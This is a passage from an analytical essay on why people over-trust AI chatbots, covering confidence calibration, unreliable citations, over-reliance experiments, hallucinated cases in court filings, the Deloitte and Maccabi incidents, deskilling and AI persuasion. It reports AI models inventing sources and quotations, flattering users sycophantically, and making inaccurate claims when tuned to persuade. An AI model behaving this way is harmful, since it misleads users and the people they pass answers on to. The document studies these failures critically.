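However, nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that worked this way. Steyvers and colleagues simulated one by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, and they chose the cut-off points that gave the best results. For GPT-3.5, the best cut-offs gave a score of 0.694, and the average across all the cut-offs they tried was 0.649. That average is still higher than the 0.589 users scored with ordinary explanations, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on the choice of cut-offs.

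The result counts against Magnus's claim that a chatbot cannot separate a conjecture from an assertion. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations left it out. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may be partly responsible, because people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. If so, developers could reduce the problem. Newer models than those in the experiment may express doubt better, but the penalty scores on SimpleQA suggest that leading models were still answering too readily in late 2025.

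### Whether citations help

A citation lets the user check an answer without relying on how convincing it sounds. The lawyer's invented court cases were easy to expose once somebody looked for them.

Invented references are harder to explain than invented birthdays because, as Kalai and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper, a publication usually appears many times in training text, on its author's web page, in catalogues and in other people's reference lists. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Magnus similarly argues that quoting a source properly means consulting it, which a language model alone cannot do, unlike ordinary library software.

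Many chatbots now search the web while they answer, so their links more often lead to real pages, but those pages do not necessarily support the claims beside them. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check answers from four AI search tools. Citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and 74.5 per cent of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. The tools whose answers people found more fluent and useful tended to have less accurate citations, so the impression an answer made was again a poor guide to its reliability.

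Those tools are now several years old, but newer ones have the same problem. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, found that about 30 per cent of the medical statements GPT-4o made while using web search had no support in the sources it cited. In the European Broadcasting Union's audit, 31 per cent of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions. An unsupported claim can still be true, so these figures are not error rates. But a user who assumes that somebody has verified a claim because it has a link will often be mistaken.

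Few people seem to open the links. The Pew Research Center (2025) examined 900 US adults' web browsing in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary in only 1 per cent of visits. Chatbot users may behave differently, and many of those searches were probably too trivial to check. Still, if readers treat links as they treated long explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, citations could make them more confident without helping them spot mistakes.

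Users can often check a chatbot's answer quickly if it links to the relevant passage of a source. If a chatbot says that a child can take ibuprofen with a certain antibiotic and links to the medicine's leaflet, a parent can look for the section on interactions. If the link leads to a 90-page report, she still has to find the relevant passage, and she may give up and believe the chatbot's summary.

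## Why people stop questioning, and how often they accept wrong answers

A parent who gives up on a 90-page report and believes the chatbot's summary may simply have stopped questioning the chatbot, without having decided that it is honest or even usually right. If she does this habitually, she trusts it in the sense Nguyen describes in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, which is to rely on something without wondering whether it will do its job.

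### The climber's rope

A beginner on a climbing wall may know that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use, but she still tests hers with a little weight and tells herself it will hold. She is relying on the rope for her life, but Nguyen thinks she does not fully trust it yet. An experienced climber gives the rope no thought and can concentrate on the climb. Arno Ilgner, who trains climbers, gets beginners to this point by having them jump off a little above their last anchor, over and over, until falling bores them. They already had good reasons to rely on the rope, but after this training they no longer need to rehearse them.

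Nguyen divides the attitude into two dispositions. The first is to accept immediately that something will work, or that what a source says is true. The second is to dismiss questions about whether to accept it. Neither is absolute. Someone who trusts a friend about films can catch him in a mistake about one cast list and still believe him about the rest.

This kind of trust can also survive general doubts. Nguyen imagines a researcher who studies how memory fails but never questions her own memory of when her doctor's appointment is. Similarly, a user may know that chatbots make things up, and agree with the general warning under the chat window, but still not question the train time a chatbot has just given her.

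People need this attitude because their time and attention are limited. Nguyen and his wife keep a shared shopping list on their phones, and whoever is at the shop buys what is on it. If he questioned whether each item was a mistake, the list would save him little. He compares trust to a resolution, which Richard Holton says includes an intention not to be talked out of it later. People rely on memory in a similar way. They act on conclusions they reached last year without remembering all the reasons, and they could not follow a long chain of reasoning if they had to keep every step in mind.

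Trusting without questioning saves effort by removing checks, so it also lets mistakes through. Nguyen's shopping list is stored in Google's software, so Google, or anyone else who can alter the list, can alter what Nguyen buys. A search engine's owner can change how it ranks pages without users noticing, and the engine depends on components from thousands of other people and institutions. Nguyen calls people technologically gullible if they build each new technology into their lives before considering what it might change.

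A climber tests the rope with every practice fall and would find out at once if it were bad, but people usually accept a chatbot's answer without testing it. After 500 answers, a user may be as bored with the question of accuracy as the climber is with falling, even though she has far less evidence that her trust is justified.

### Trust with little moral content and few doubts

Baier would probably say that the climber merely relies on her rope, since a rope cannot betray anyone. Nguyen replies that people do talk of being betrayed by objects. He quotes an earthquake survivor who felt "betrayed by the ground underneath you", and notes that people say the same of a failing memory. He thinks they feel betrayed because the thing had become so closely part of their own functioning. He would only be annoyed if his bookshelf collapsed, but he would react much more sharply if his car's steering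 failed, because he uses the car almost as an extension of himself.

He does not think the ground has done anything wrong, and he acknowledges that some readers will take all this as metaphor. If they are right, he may have described a strong form of reliance rather than trust. That would matter for how trust is defined, but the danger would be the same, because a person who has stopped questioning a source is just as exposed to its errors.

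Sanford Goldberg would direct the feeling of betrayal at the manufacturer. Nguyen replies that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope wants to know how worn it is, and knowing that its maker had good intentions doesn't help her. This reply works less well for chatbots, because the company keeps changing the product after people have started using it, so asking whether to trust a chatbot is partly asking whether to trust the company.

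Nguyen offers his account as an addition to those of Baier, Jones and Hawley, not a replacement, and a person can trust in both ways at once. But he describes a car accident after which he kept one kind of trust and lost the other. Another driver had lost control and hit him head-on. Afterwards he believed in the average driver's goodwill as much as before, and he relied on other drivers just as much because he still had to drive, but he could no longer do so without constant suspicion.

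The scale from thin to thick trust ranks accounts of trust by how much the truster morally expects of the trusted party, but how much someone expects of a source is separate from how far she has stopped questioning it. A climber's trust in her rope is very thin by this measure, yet she stakes her life on it without continuing to question it. A patient may expect honesty and kindness from her surgeon, which is fairly thick trust, and still ask for a second opinion. Similarly, a user who became convinced that her chatbot has no goodwill might still believe everything it tells her.

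Nguyen's account also answers Viehoff's worry that people who cannot trust AI cannot distrust it either. For Nguyen, distrusting something means actively questioning it, as someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes questions each step. People can distrust a chatbot in this sense without believing it has commitments or motives.

### How conversation lowers suspicion

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words and turning people's statements into questions. It had no knowledge of what they were talking about. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The program gave its name to the ELIZA effect, which Pritchard blames for users' feelings of betrayal by chatbots.

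Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, explain how something similar happens with chatbots, using the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples. They use the philosopher Don Ihde's term "quasi-other" for a machine that people treat as more than an object but less than an animal or a person. ChatGPT's answers appeared word by word, almost as if somebody were typing. Bard paused before it replied, which could look like thinking. Both used the word "I", could answer badly worded questions and let users object or ask for more. Blake Lemoine, who worked at Google on the model behind Bard, became convinced that the model was conscious.

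People can also come to trust a chatbot without ever thinking of it as a person. Regular users soon stop noticing the interface, and most answers are easy to read. Heersmink and colleagues describe both as kinds of transparency, in contrast to the opacity of the model itself. A user can therefore ask questions for an hour without anything making her pause. Her state of mind is close to that of the experienced climber.

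A false answer makes a user stop and question the system only if she recognises that it is false. In March 2023 ChatGPT told one user that Leonardo da Vinci painted the *Mona Lisa* in 1815. Someone who knows that Leonardo died in 1519 would stop at once and might start to doubt the earlier answers too, but someone who doesn't know this would read on.

Heersmink and colleagues add that people's habits of believing one another make this worse. Tyler Burge argues that a hearer may believe a speaker by default because intelligible statements normally come from a rational source, but an AI's hallucinations are intelligible too. Theories of testimony that require positive reasons for belief help little, because many people would count a confident manner as such a reason. A user who applies either rule to an AI as she would to a person can therefore end up believing something made up.

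Goldman suggested better ways for a layperson to judge an expert: look at her record, her interests and biases, and what other experts think of her. Heersmink and colleagues think these methods are hard to apply to a chatbot while its maker keeps the training data secret. A smooth conversation may also stop people from trying them.

This is a plausible account of how trust could arise, but Heersmink and colleagues did not test it. They rely on other people's research for the claim that people trust chatbots more when the chatbots seem more human. Their account also combines two possible causes of trust that could occur separately. If people trust a chatbot because they treat it as a quasi-other, those who credit it with a mind should accept more of its answers. But if they trust it because it is easy to use, they might trust a plain search box just as much if it returned a single fluent paragraph.

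### Two rates for measuring over-reliance

Accepting an answer without question is not always a mistake, because the answer is often right. Over-reliance means accepting a system's wrong answer when the user could have avoided the error. To measure it, researchers can ask people to answer a question alone, show them the system's answer, and let them revise their own. They can then work out how often people who were wrong switch when the system is right, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the system is wrong.

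Suppose four people answer the same 200 questions, and each gets 100 right without help. The chatbot gets 160 right. For each person, only the chatbot is right on 80 questions, and only the person is right on 20. Both are right on another 80 and wrong on the last 20.

| Person | Switches to right advice | Resists wrong advice | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 160 (80%) |
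| Accepts most advice | 60 of 80 (75%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 148 (74%) |
| Is wary | 40 of 80 (50%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 138 (69%) |
| Ignores the chatbot | 0 of 80 (0%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 100 (50%) |

The person who accepts everything over-relies the most and also gets the highest score. Neither a final score nor the share of advice someone accepts is therefore enough to tell whether they over-rely. Someone who always told good advice from bad would score 180, so the person who accepts everything loses 20 questions by not telling them apart. Her score would also fall the most if the chatbot got worse, because it would drop by as much as the chatbot's.

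Psychologists studied this problem long before chatbots. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote about "automation bias", the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of watching and checking for oneself. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without one. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it were more likely to miss the event than those without it. Students with the aid also tended to follow its recommendations when their instruments contradicted them.

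Chatbot users can make both of the errors that psychologists call omission and commission. A user who believes a chatbot's wrong answer about a dose makes an error of commission. If she never asks about a dangerous combination of medicines because the chatbot didn't mention it, she makes an error of omission. Experiments that mark people's answers to set questions can only detect errors of commission, so they may miss much of the harm.

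### Experiments on "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people treat a chatbot's answers to puzzles. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, and distinguish it from handing over part of a task while continuing to think, as someone does with a calculator.

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The right answer is 5 cents. Participants had seven such puzzles and could consult a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen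 at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those without it got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct but 31.5 per cent when its answer was wrong, even though they opened it on only about half of the puzzles.

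The second experiment had 485 participants and limited some of them to 30 seconds per puzzle. The third had 450 participants, some of whom earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The last two columns below cover only puzzles on which people opened the chatbot.

| Condition | Right without the chatbot | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
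|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The figure of about 80 per cent for wrong advice isn't a rate of over-reliance. Shaw and Nave did not ask people for an answer before they saw the chatbot's, so we don't know how many changed their minds. The wrong advice was also the answer people tend to give on their own. Someone who already thought the ball cost 10 cents, then opened the chatbot and read the same answer, counts as having followed wrong advice, although she would have been wrong anyway.

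The accuracy scores give a better idea of the harm. In the first experiment, the share of right answers fell from 45.8 per cent without the chatbot to 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. So wrong advice spoiled at least 14 of every 46 answers that people would have got right, or nearly a third. Correct advice raised the share to 71.0 per cent, so it corrected at least 25 of every 54 answers that would have been wrong. These minimum figures cover everyone with access to the chatbot, including people who never opened it, so regular users probably lost and gained more. In the second experiment, people without a time limit who opened the chatbot at least twice got 80.0 per cent right when it was right and 20.4 per cent when it was wrong. But they had chosen to use it, so they may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their scores.

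Rewards and feedback seem to have helped a good deal. People who got them rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for people who didn't. But the people who got them were also much better at the puzzles without the chatbot, and it is easier to reject a wrong answer after working out the right one. With rewards and feedback, the share of right answers fell from 64.2 per cent without the chatbot to 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Without rewards and feedback, it fell from 42.4 to 30.7 per cent. In both groups, wrong advice made people miss at least 28 or 29 per cent of the puzzles they would otherwise have got right. The comparison is rough, since each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot, but it suggests that the rewards and feedback did more to make people think than to make them wary of the chatbot. Shaw and Nave also introduced the two together,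 so we can't tell which of them mattered.

People followed wrong advice about as often with a time limit (72.3 per cent) as without one (74.6 per cent), though the limit made them worse at the puzzles. Shaw and Nave counted unfinished puzzles as wrong answers, which may be why people with a time limit seem to have followed right advice less often.

Having the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77.0 per cent with it and 65.3 per cent without it, and people who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third, people rated their confidence in each answer and were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. This fits the calibration gap that Steyvers and colleagues found.

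Shaw and Nave interpret this as people ceasing to think for themselves. Across the three experiments and a small online repeat of the first, people who opened the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2 per cent of the time, and they count every one of these cases as surrender. But Shaw and Nave recorded people's answers, not how people reached them, so someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered. In most conditions, people followed right advice noticeably more often than wrong advice, so at least some of them were judging it.

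Accepting the advice was not foolish either. Most participants presumably knew ChatGPT as a program that does well on puzzles, and they had no reason to suspect that someone had instructed it to give wrong answers. Shaw and Nave agree that deferring to a better system can be sensible. That excuse is weaker for the group with feedback, who learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right and still followed wrong advice more than half the time.

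It is hard to say whether people would do better or worse outside the laboratory. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models make fewer mistakes on problems like these, so users would have fewer wrong answers to accept but also less reason to become suspicious. About half of the chatbot's answers in the experiments were wrong, which gave participants far more warning than most users get. On the other hand, participants had little at stake in the puzzles, and people may take more care over a medicine or a mortgage. The findings may have significant implications for anyone who manages people, as Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the school where Shaw and Nave work, says, but seven puzzles can't show how a manager would use a chatbot's sales forecast. Shaw and Nave list the laboratory setting and the single type of task among the study's limitations.

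### Whether people accept answers because they see a mind or a friend

Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on a short scale of trust in AI followed wrong advice more often. In the first experiment, an increase of one standard deviation in the trust score was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. These results might seem to suggest that thick trust is to blame, and that people accept wrong answers because they have come to see the chatbot as a friend.

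However, the scale comes from research on automated systems, so someone with a high score may think only that the chatbot works well, without expecting goodwill from it. Participants also completed the scale after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have led some to report more trust. Participants who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice, and across all the experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were less affected by whether the chatbot was right.

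Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested more directly whether people who attribute a mind to a model trust it more. They asked people to rate a language model's mental capacities, then let them revise their answers to questions after seeing its advice. People who rated the model as more intelligent took more of its advice. Those who thought it more conscious did not, and those who thought it more capable of feeling tended to take less.

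This is a correlation, but it counts against the idea that people must see a chatbot as a companion before they believe it. It fits thin trust better, since intelligence, unlike feelings, is a reason to expect right answers. Humanlike conversation may still matter, as Heersmink and colleagues argue, because it may make a chatbot seem intelligent. A user might then accept its answers as she would a clever stranger's, without thinking that it cares about her.

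In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared how people responded to flattering and less flattering AI replies about conflicts with others, including conflicts in their own lives. Flattering replies made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make peace, but people rated these replies as better and trusted the model more. Because Cheng and colleagues assigned the type of reply at random, the flattery itself probably caused these differences.

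A chatbot that takes a user's side in a quarrel can seem to have the loyalty and concern that thick trust depends on. But a trustworthy friend would sometimes tell the user she was wrong, so constant support is a reason to doubt the chatbot's honesty. Such flattery probably matters most in personal advice, where people want support and can seldom look up the right answer. It is less clear that flattery would make anyone more likely to believe a factual error, such as a wrong date.

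### What people report about checking

Surveys can reach far more people than experiments and cover everyday use. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of employees and the public in 47 countries, most employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. This shows that people skip checks at work as well as when solving puzzles in laboratories.

A survey that asks employees whether they check AI output doesn't show how often they over-rely on it. An employee who didn't check a suggested title for a birthday email could give the same reply as one who didn't check the figures in a tax return, and neither reply shows whether the output was wrong. Employees may also hide careless habits, or admit to them more readily when the survey is anonymous. Their habits at work, where a manager may find the mistake, could differ from their habits at home when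 they ask about their health.

Nguyen's account suggests that people who have stopped questioning a source don't usually notice that they trust it. He did not notice how much he trusted other drivers until one of them hit him. Similarly, a chatbot user may not remember deciding not to check an answer, because she never considered checking it. If so, surveys would tend to miss the people who trust chatbots most completely.

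## What follows when wrong answers pass unchecked

People who accept a wrong answer from a chatbot often pass it on in a report, a court filing or a message to a colleague. The recipient may not know that a chatbot was involved. A client who reads a consultant's report trusts the consultant, and that trust is often fairly thick, because she expects a professional to have checked what he signs. A claim that nobody had good reason to believe can then gain credibility because people trust one another.

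### Invented cases in court filings

Many of the best-documented examples come from court filings, because judges and opposing lawyers check the cases cited, and judges publish what they find. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer in Louisiana who used Claude to write a motion in a personal injury case. A law clerk noticed that some quotations in the first draft were made up. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he granted part of the motion, but fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

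The lawyer had more warning than most users get, since the clerk had already shown him that the draft contained made-up material. He asked the AI that had made the errors to correct them, which was the same mistake as that of the lawyer who asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether its cases were real.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By May 2026 it held 1,398. The AI vendor Vaquill found 2,184 in the version of 10 October 2026, roughly three times the December total, and 1,492 of them were from the United States.

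These figures don't show how often lawyers file invented cases. Charlotin includes a decision only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions where AI use was only alleged. The database misses fabrications that nobody noticed, and some of the increase may come from judges looking harder. Many recent entries involve people who represented themselves and had no colleague to check their work.

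### A report with invented references

Deloitte Australia charged the Australian government 440,000 Australian dollars, or about US$290,000 according to Newsday (2025), for a report on the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The government published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist, and the report also cited nonexistent research papers and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) recounts in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*.

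Rudge alerted journalists, and the Australian Financial Review reported the errors in late August. A revised version came out in October, with the invented material removed and a note that the work had involved an OpenAI model. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The letter doesn't mention AI or explain which checks staff had skipped, but it acknowledges the firm's "position of trust". This fits the view that trust belongs to people, because the government could demand an apology and a refund from Deloitte but not from the model.

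Deloitte insisted that the corrections did not affect the report's findings, which may be true if the findings rested on other evidence. Even so, the invented references misled readers by making the report look better supported than it was. If the findings did rely on those references, removing them also left a gap in the evidence.

A US appeals court criticised a judge for a similar defence. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. His order named the wrong parties and misquoted the law. Wingate later explained that a clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, which had skipped his office's usual review, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* (2026). He replaced the order, but the new version cited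 a 1974 decision that doesn't seem to exist, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025) points out.

Wingate's court called the errors "clerical" and said they had not affected its reasoning, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). In October 2026 the appeals court threw out a later injunction in the case and reassigned the case to another judge. It objected that Wingate had cut the false material without explaining why the order should stand without it, in a passage quoted in The National Law Review's *Legal analysis so poor that it hardly deserves the label* (2026). The AI errors were only part of its reason, because it also thought his legal analysis was poor.

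### A football match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety group run by Birmingham's city council advised Aston Villa not to sell tickets to supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv for a match the following month. The group relied heavily on West Midlands Police, who described disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024. Two official inquiries later examined what the police had told it.

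The group's chair had asked the police for a clearer justification, and a commander replied by letter on 10 October. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by British MPs, some of the questionable claims in his letter came from an AI search. The group decided on the ban on 16 October. After public criticism, it met again on 24 October to reconsider, and the police gave it a longer written report, which said Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham in November 2023. The two clubs had played no such match.

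Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that some of the material in the report had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had not helped to prepare it. A member of the force told Cooke's inspectors that the match came from Microsoft Copilot. But the chief constable had told MPs in December that it came from "social media scraping", and in January that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this a few days later. The MPs accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot but criticised him for not finding out.

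The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because it first appeared eight days later. The effect of the AI material in the earlier letter is harder to judge. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group on 16 October, but he thought those errors would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. Some false claims had human sources. For example, the chief constable later described the police's claim that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers as a "professional assumption". Cooke and the MPs both concluded that confirmation bias had made the police too ready to accept claims that fitted their view of the Maccabi supporters. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) was still investigating the former chief constable and four others in August 2026.

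### Errors that many people share

In all these cases, someone who had not relied on the AI noticed the error. Rudge knew Crawford's work, and the Dutch police knew what had happened in Amsterdam. If everyone consulted the same model, fewer people would be in a position to object.

Suppose five people each ask a different source the same yes-or-no question, and each source is right 90 per cent of the time. If the sources make their mistakes independently, the probability that at least three of them are right is

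10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 ≈ 0.991

If five people each ask a different, independent source that is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 99 per cent of the time. If all five ask one model that is equally accurate and gives everyone the same answer, the majority is right only 90 per cent of the time. All five would then be wrong together once in ten questions, compared with once in 100,000 for the independent sources. The five people can't tell from their agreement which situation they are in.

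Real sources usually fall somewhere in between. If all five sources share half of their errors, the majority is right about 95 per cent of the time. Replacing several good sources with one model lowers accuracy, but five independent people who are each right 70 per cent of the time produce a correct majority only about 84 per cent of the time, so they would do better to use the shared model.

Using a different company's model helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, wrong answers picked at random would match only a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.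 People share errors too, such as the 10-cent answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, so some of the overlap may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer.

Marchal and colleagues also worry that if most people rely on similar AI systems, they may come to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same way, and that less mainstream knowledge may become harder to find. This is a forecast. Kim and colleagues measured what models have in common, so their results don't show whether people's thinking is becoming more alike.

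### Errors that return as sources

A false answer can also end up in the material that people and AI systems later consult. Marchal and colleagues imagine an AI system preparing a report on market sentiment. It picks up a fictional story about a company's collapse from social media and reports it as news, and other systems then repeat it. A reader who finds the story in five places may think five sources have confirmed it.

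The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has no scientific meaning, yet it has appeared in more than 20 scientific papers. In a 2025 article for The Conversation, Aaron Snoswell and colleagues traced it to papers from the 1950s, which a scanning program had misread by joining unrelated words across two columns. Its later spread seems to be partly due to a translation error from Persian. The phrase also got into the text used to train language models, and some models produced it when Snoswell and colleagues gave them passages from the old papers to continue. An error can therefore last for decades, though these findings don't establish how many of the papers got the phrase from a chatbot.

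Errors can also spread through court orders, because lawyers cite those orders. Charlotin lists a 2026 case in which the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order after finding invented cases in it. If nobody had noticed, a lawyer could later have cited a real order that rested on invented cases.

Some researchers fear that models will deteriorate as more of their training text comes from other models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each mainly on the previous one's output. The later models lost rare content and eventually produced nonsense. But in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not collapse if the generated text was added to the original human text instead of replacing it. This is closer to what developers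 do, so a general collapse looks avoidable. Neither experiment tested whether particular errors persist, so a single false claim could still survive.

### Loss of skill

People who rely on AI may lose some of the skill they need to catch its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without the AI. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

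However, Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards, and a heavier workload could also make doctors miss growths. Even when doctors used the AI in the later period, they found adenomas in about 25 per cent of patients, a smaller share than before it arrived. Loss of skill could contribute to that too, but the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas.

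An experiment in Turkish schools provides stronger evidence about learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), gave nearly 1,000 pupils maths practice with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that offered hints, or with no AI. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam taken without it. They had failed to learn a skill, which is different from an experienced doctor losing one. The version with hints largely avoided the harm, which suggests that better design can prevent some of it.

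Losing a skill matters more when that skill is the only check on an AI's answers. Few people regret being slow at long division, but a doctor who has stopped looking carefully may make an error of omission by missing a growth that the AI fails to mark.

Marchal and colleagues fear that systems that solve problems before people have put them into words could weaken curiosity, and that whole fields could become impossible to follow without AI. They support their concern about deskilling with research on critical thinking and learning, but a study lasting a few months cannot show how a society will change over decades.

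### Persuasion and accuracy

An AI system used to persuade people can spread errors faster than one that only answers questions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which were instructed to persuade. They measured how far people's views moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation, and checked more than 466,000 factual claims the models made.

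Training models to be persuasive and telling them to use plenty of facts and evidence increased their persuasiveness the most. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. The most persuasive set-up moved people about 16 points on average, and about 26 if they initially disagreed. But about 30 per cent of its factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average across the experiments. In general, changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

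This doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade better than truths. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use invented facts, it was no more persuasive than one told simply to use facts. More likely, a model that must produce 20 facts in a few minutes runs out of well-supported ones. A listener who takes the number of facts as a sign of reliability would then be misled, much as long explanations misled people in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues.

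In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI changed people's minds more than champion debaters did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Both studies measured the effect on people who had agreed to take part in such a conversation. Outside an experiment, many would leave the conversation or never start it, so the results don't show how far AI has already shifted public opinion.

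### AI as a corrector of false beliefs

The same ability can make people's beliefs more accurate. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. About a quarter of those who had believed their theory no longer did. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

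Later experiments suggest why the conversations worked. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when the model had to argue without factual evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about equally well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. The evidence therefore seems to have mattered more than any trust in machines or suspicion of them. Both follow-ups share authors with the original study, though, so replications by independent teams would be more convincing.

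In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had about 2,700 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the ordinary version had similar effects. People rated the model that argued for the conspiracy more favourably and came away trusting AI more. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote conspiracies. A further conversation correcting the false claims reversed the increase in belief.

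People can't tell from how convincing a chatbot is whether it is making their beliefs more or less accurate. That depends partly on the chatbot's instructions, which users usually don't see, and therefore on whoever wrote them.

### Whether AI should judge what is true

If AI can correct false beliefs, governments and social media companies may want to let it decide which claims people see. Marchal and colleagues hope AI could become an "epistemic backstop" that flags errors in political debate as they occur. They also imagine it helping a patient question a doctor by explaining jargon and checking the advice for conflicts of interest.

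*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* warns against treating AI as superior to "knowledge intermediaries", the people who carry knowledge from experts to the public. It argues that designers of a system to detect misinformation face a circular problem. They need to know which claims are false to tell whether the system works, but they also need to know that their method of identifying false claims works. Such systems mostly respond to features common in misinformation, so they may let through a false claim that looks respectable and block a true one that looks suspicious.

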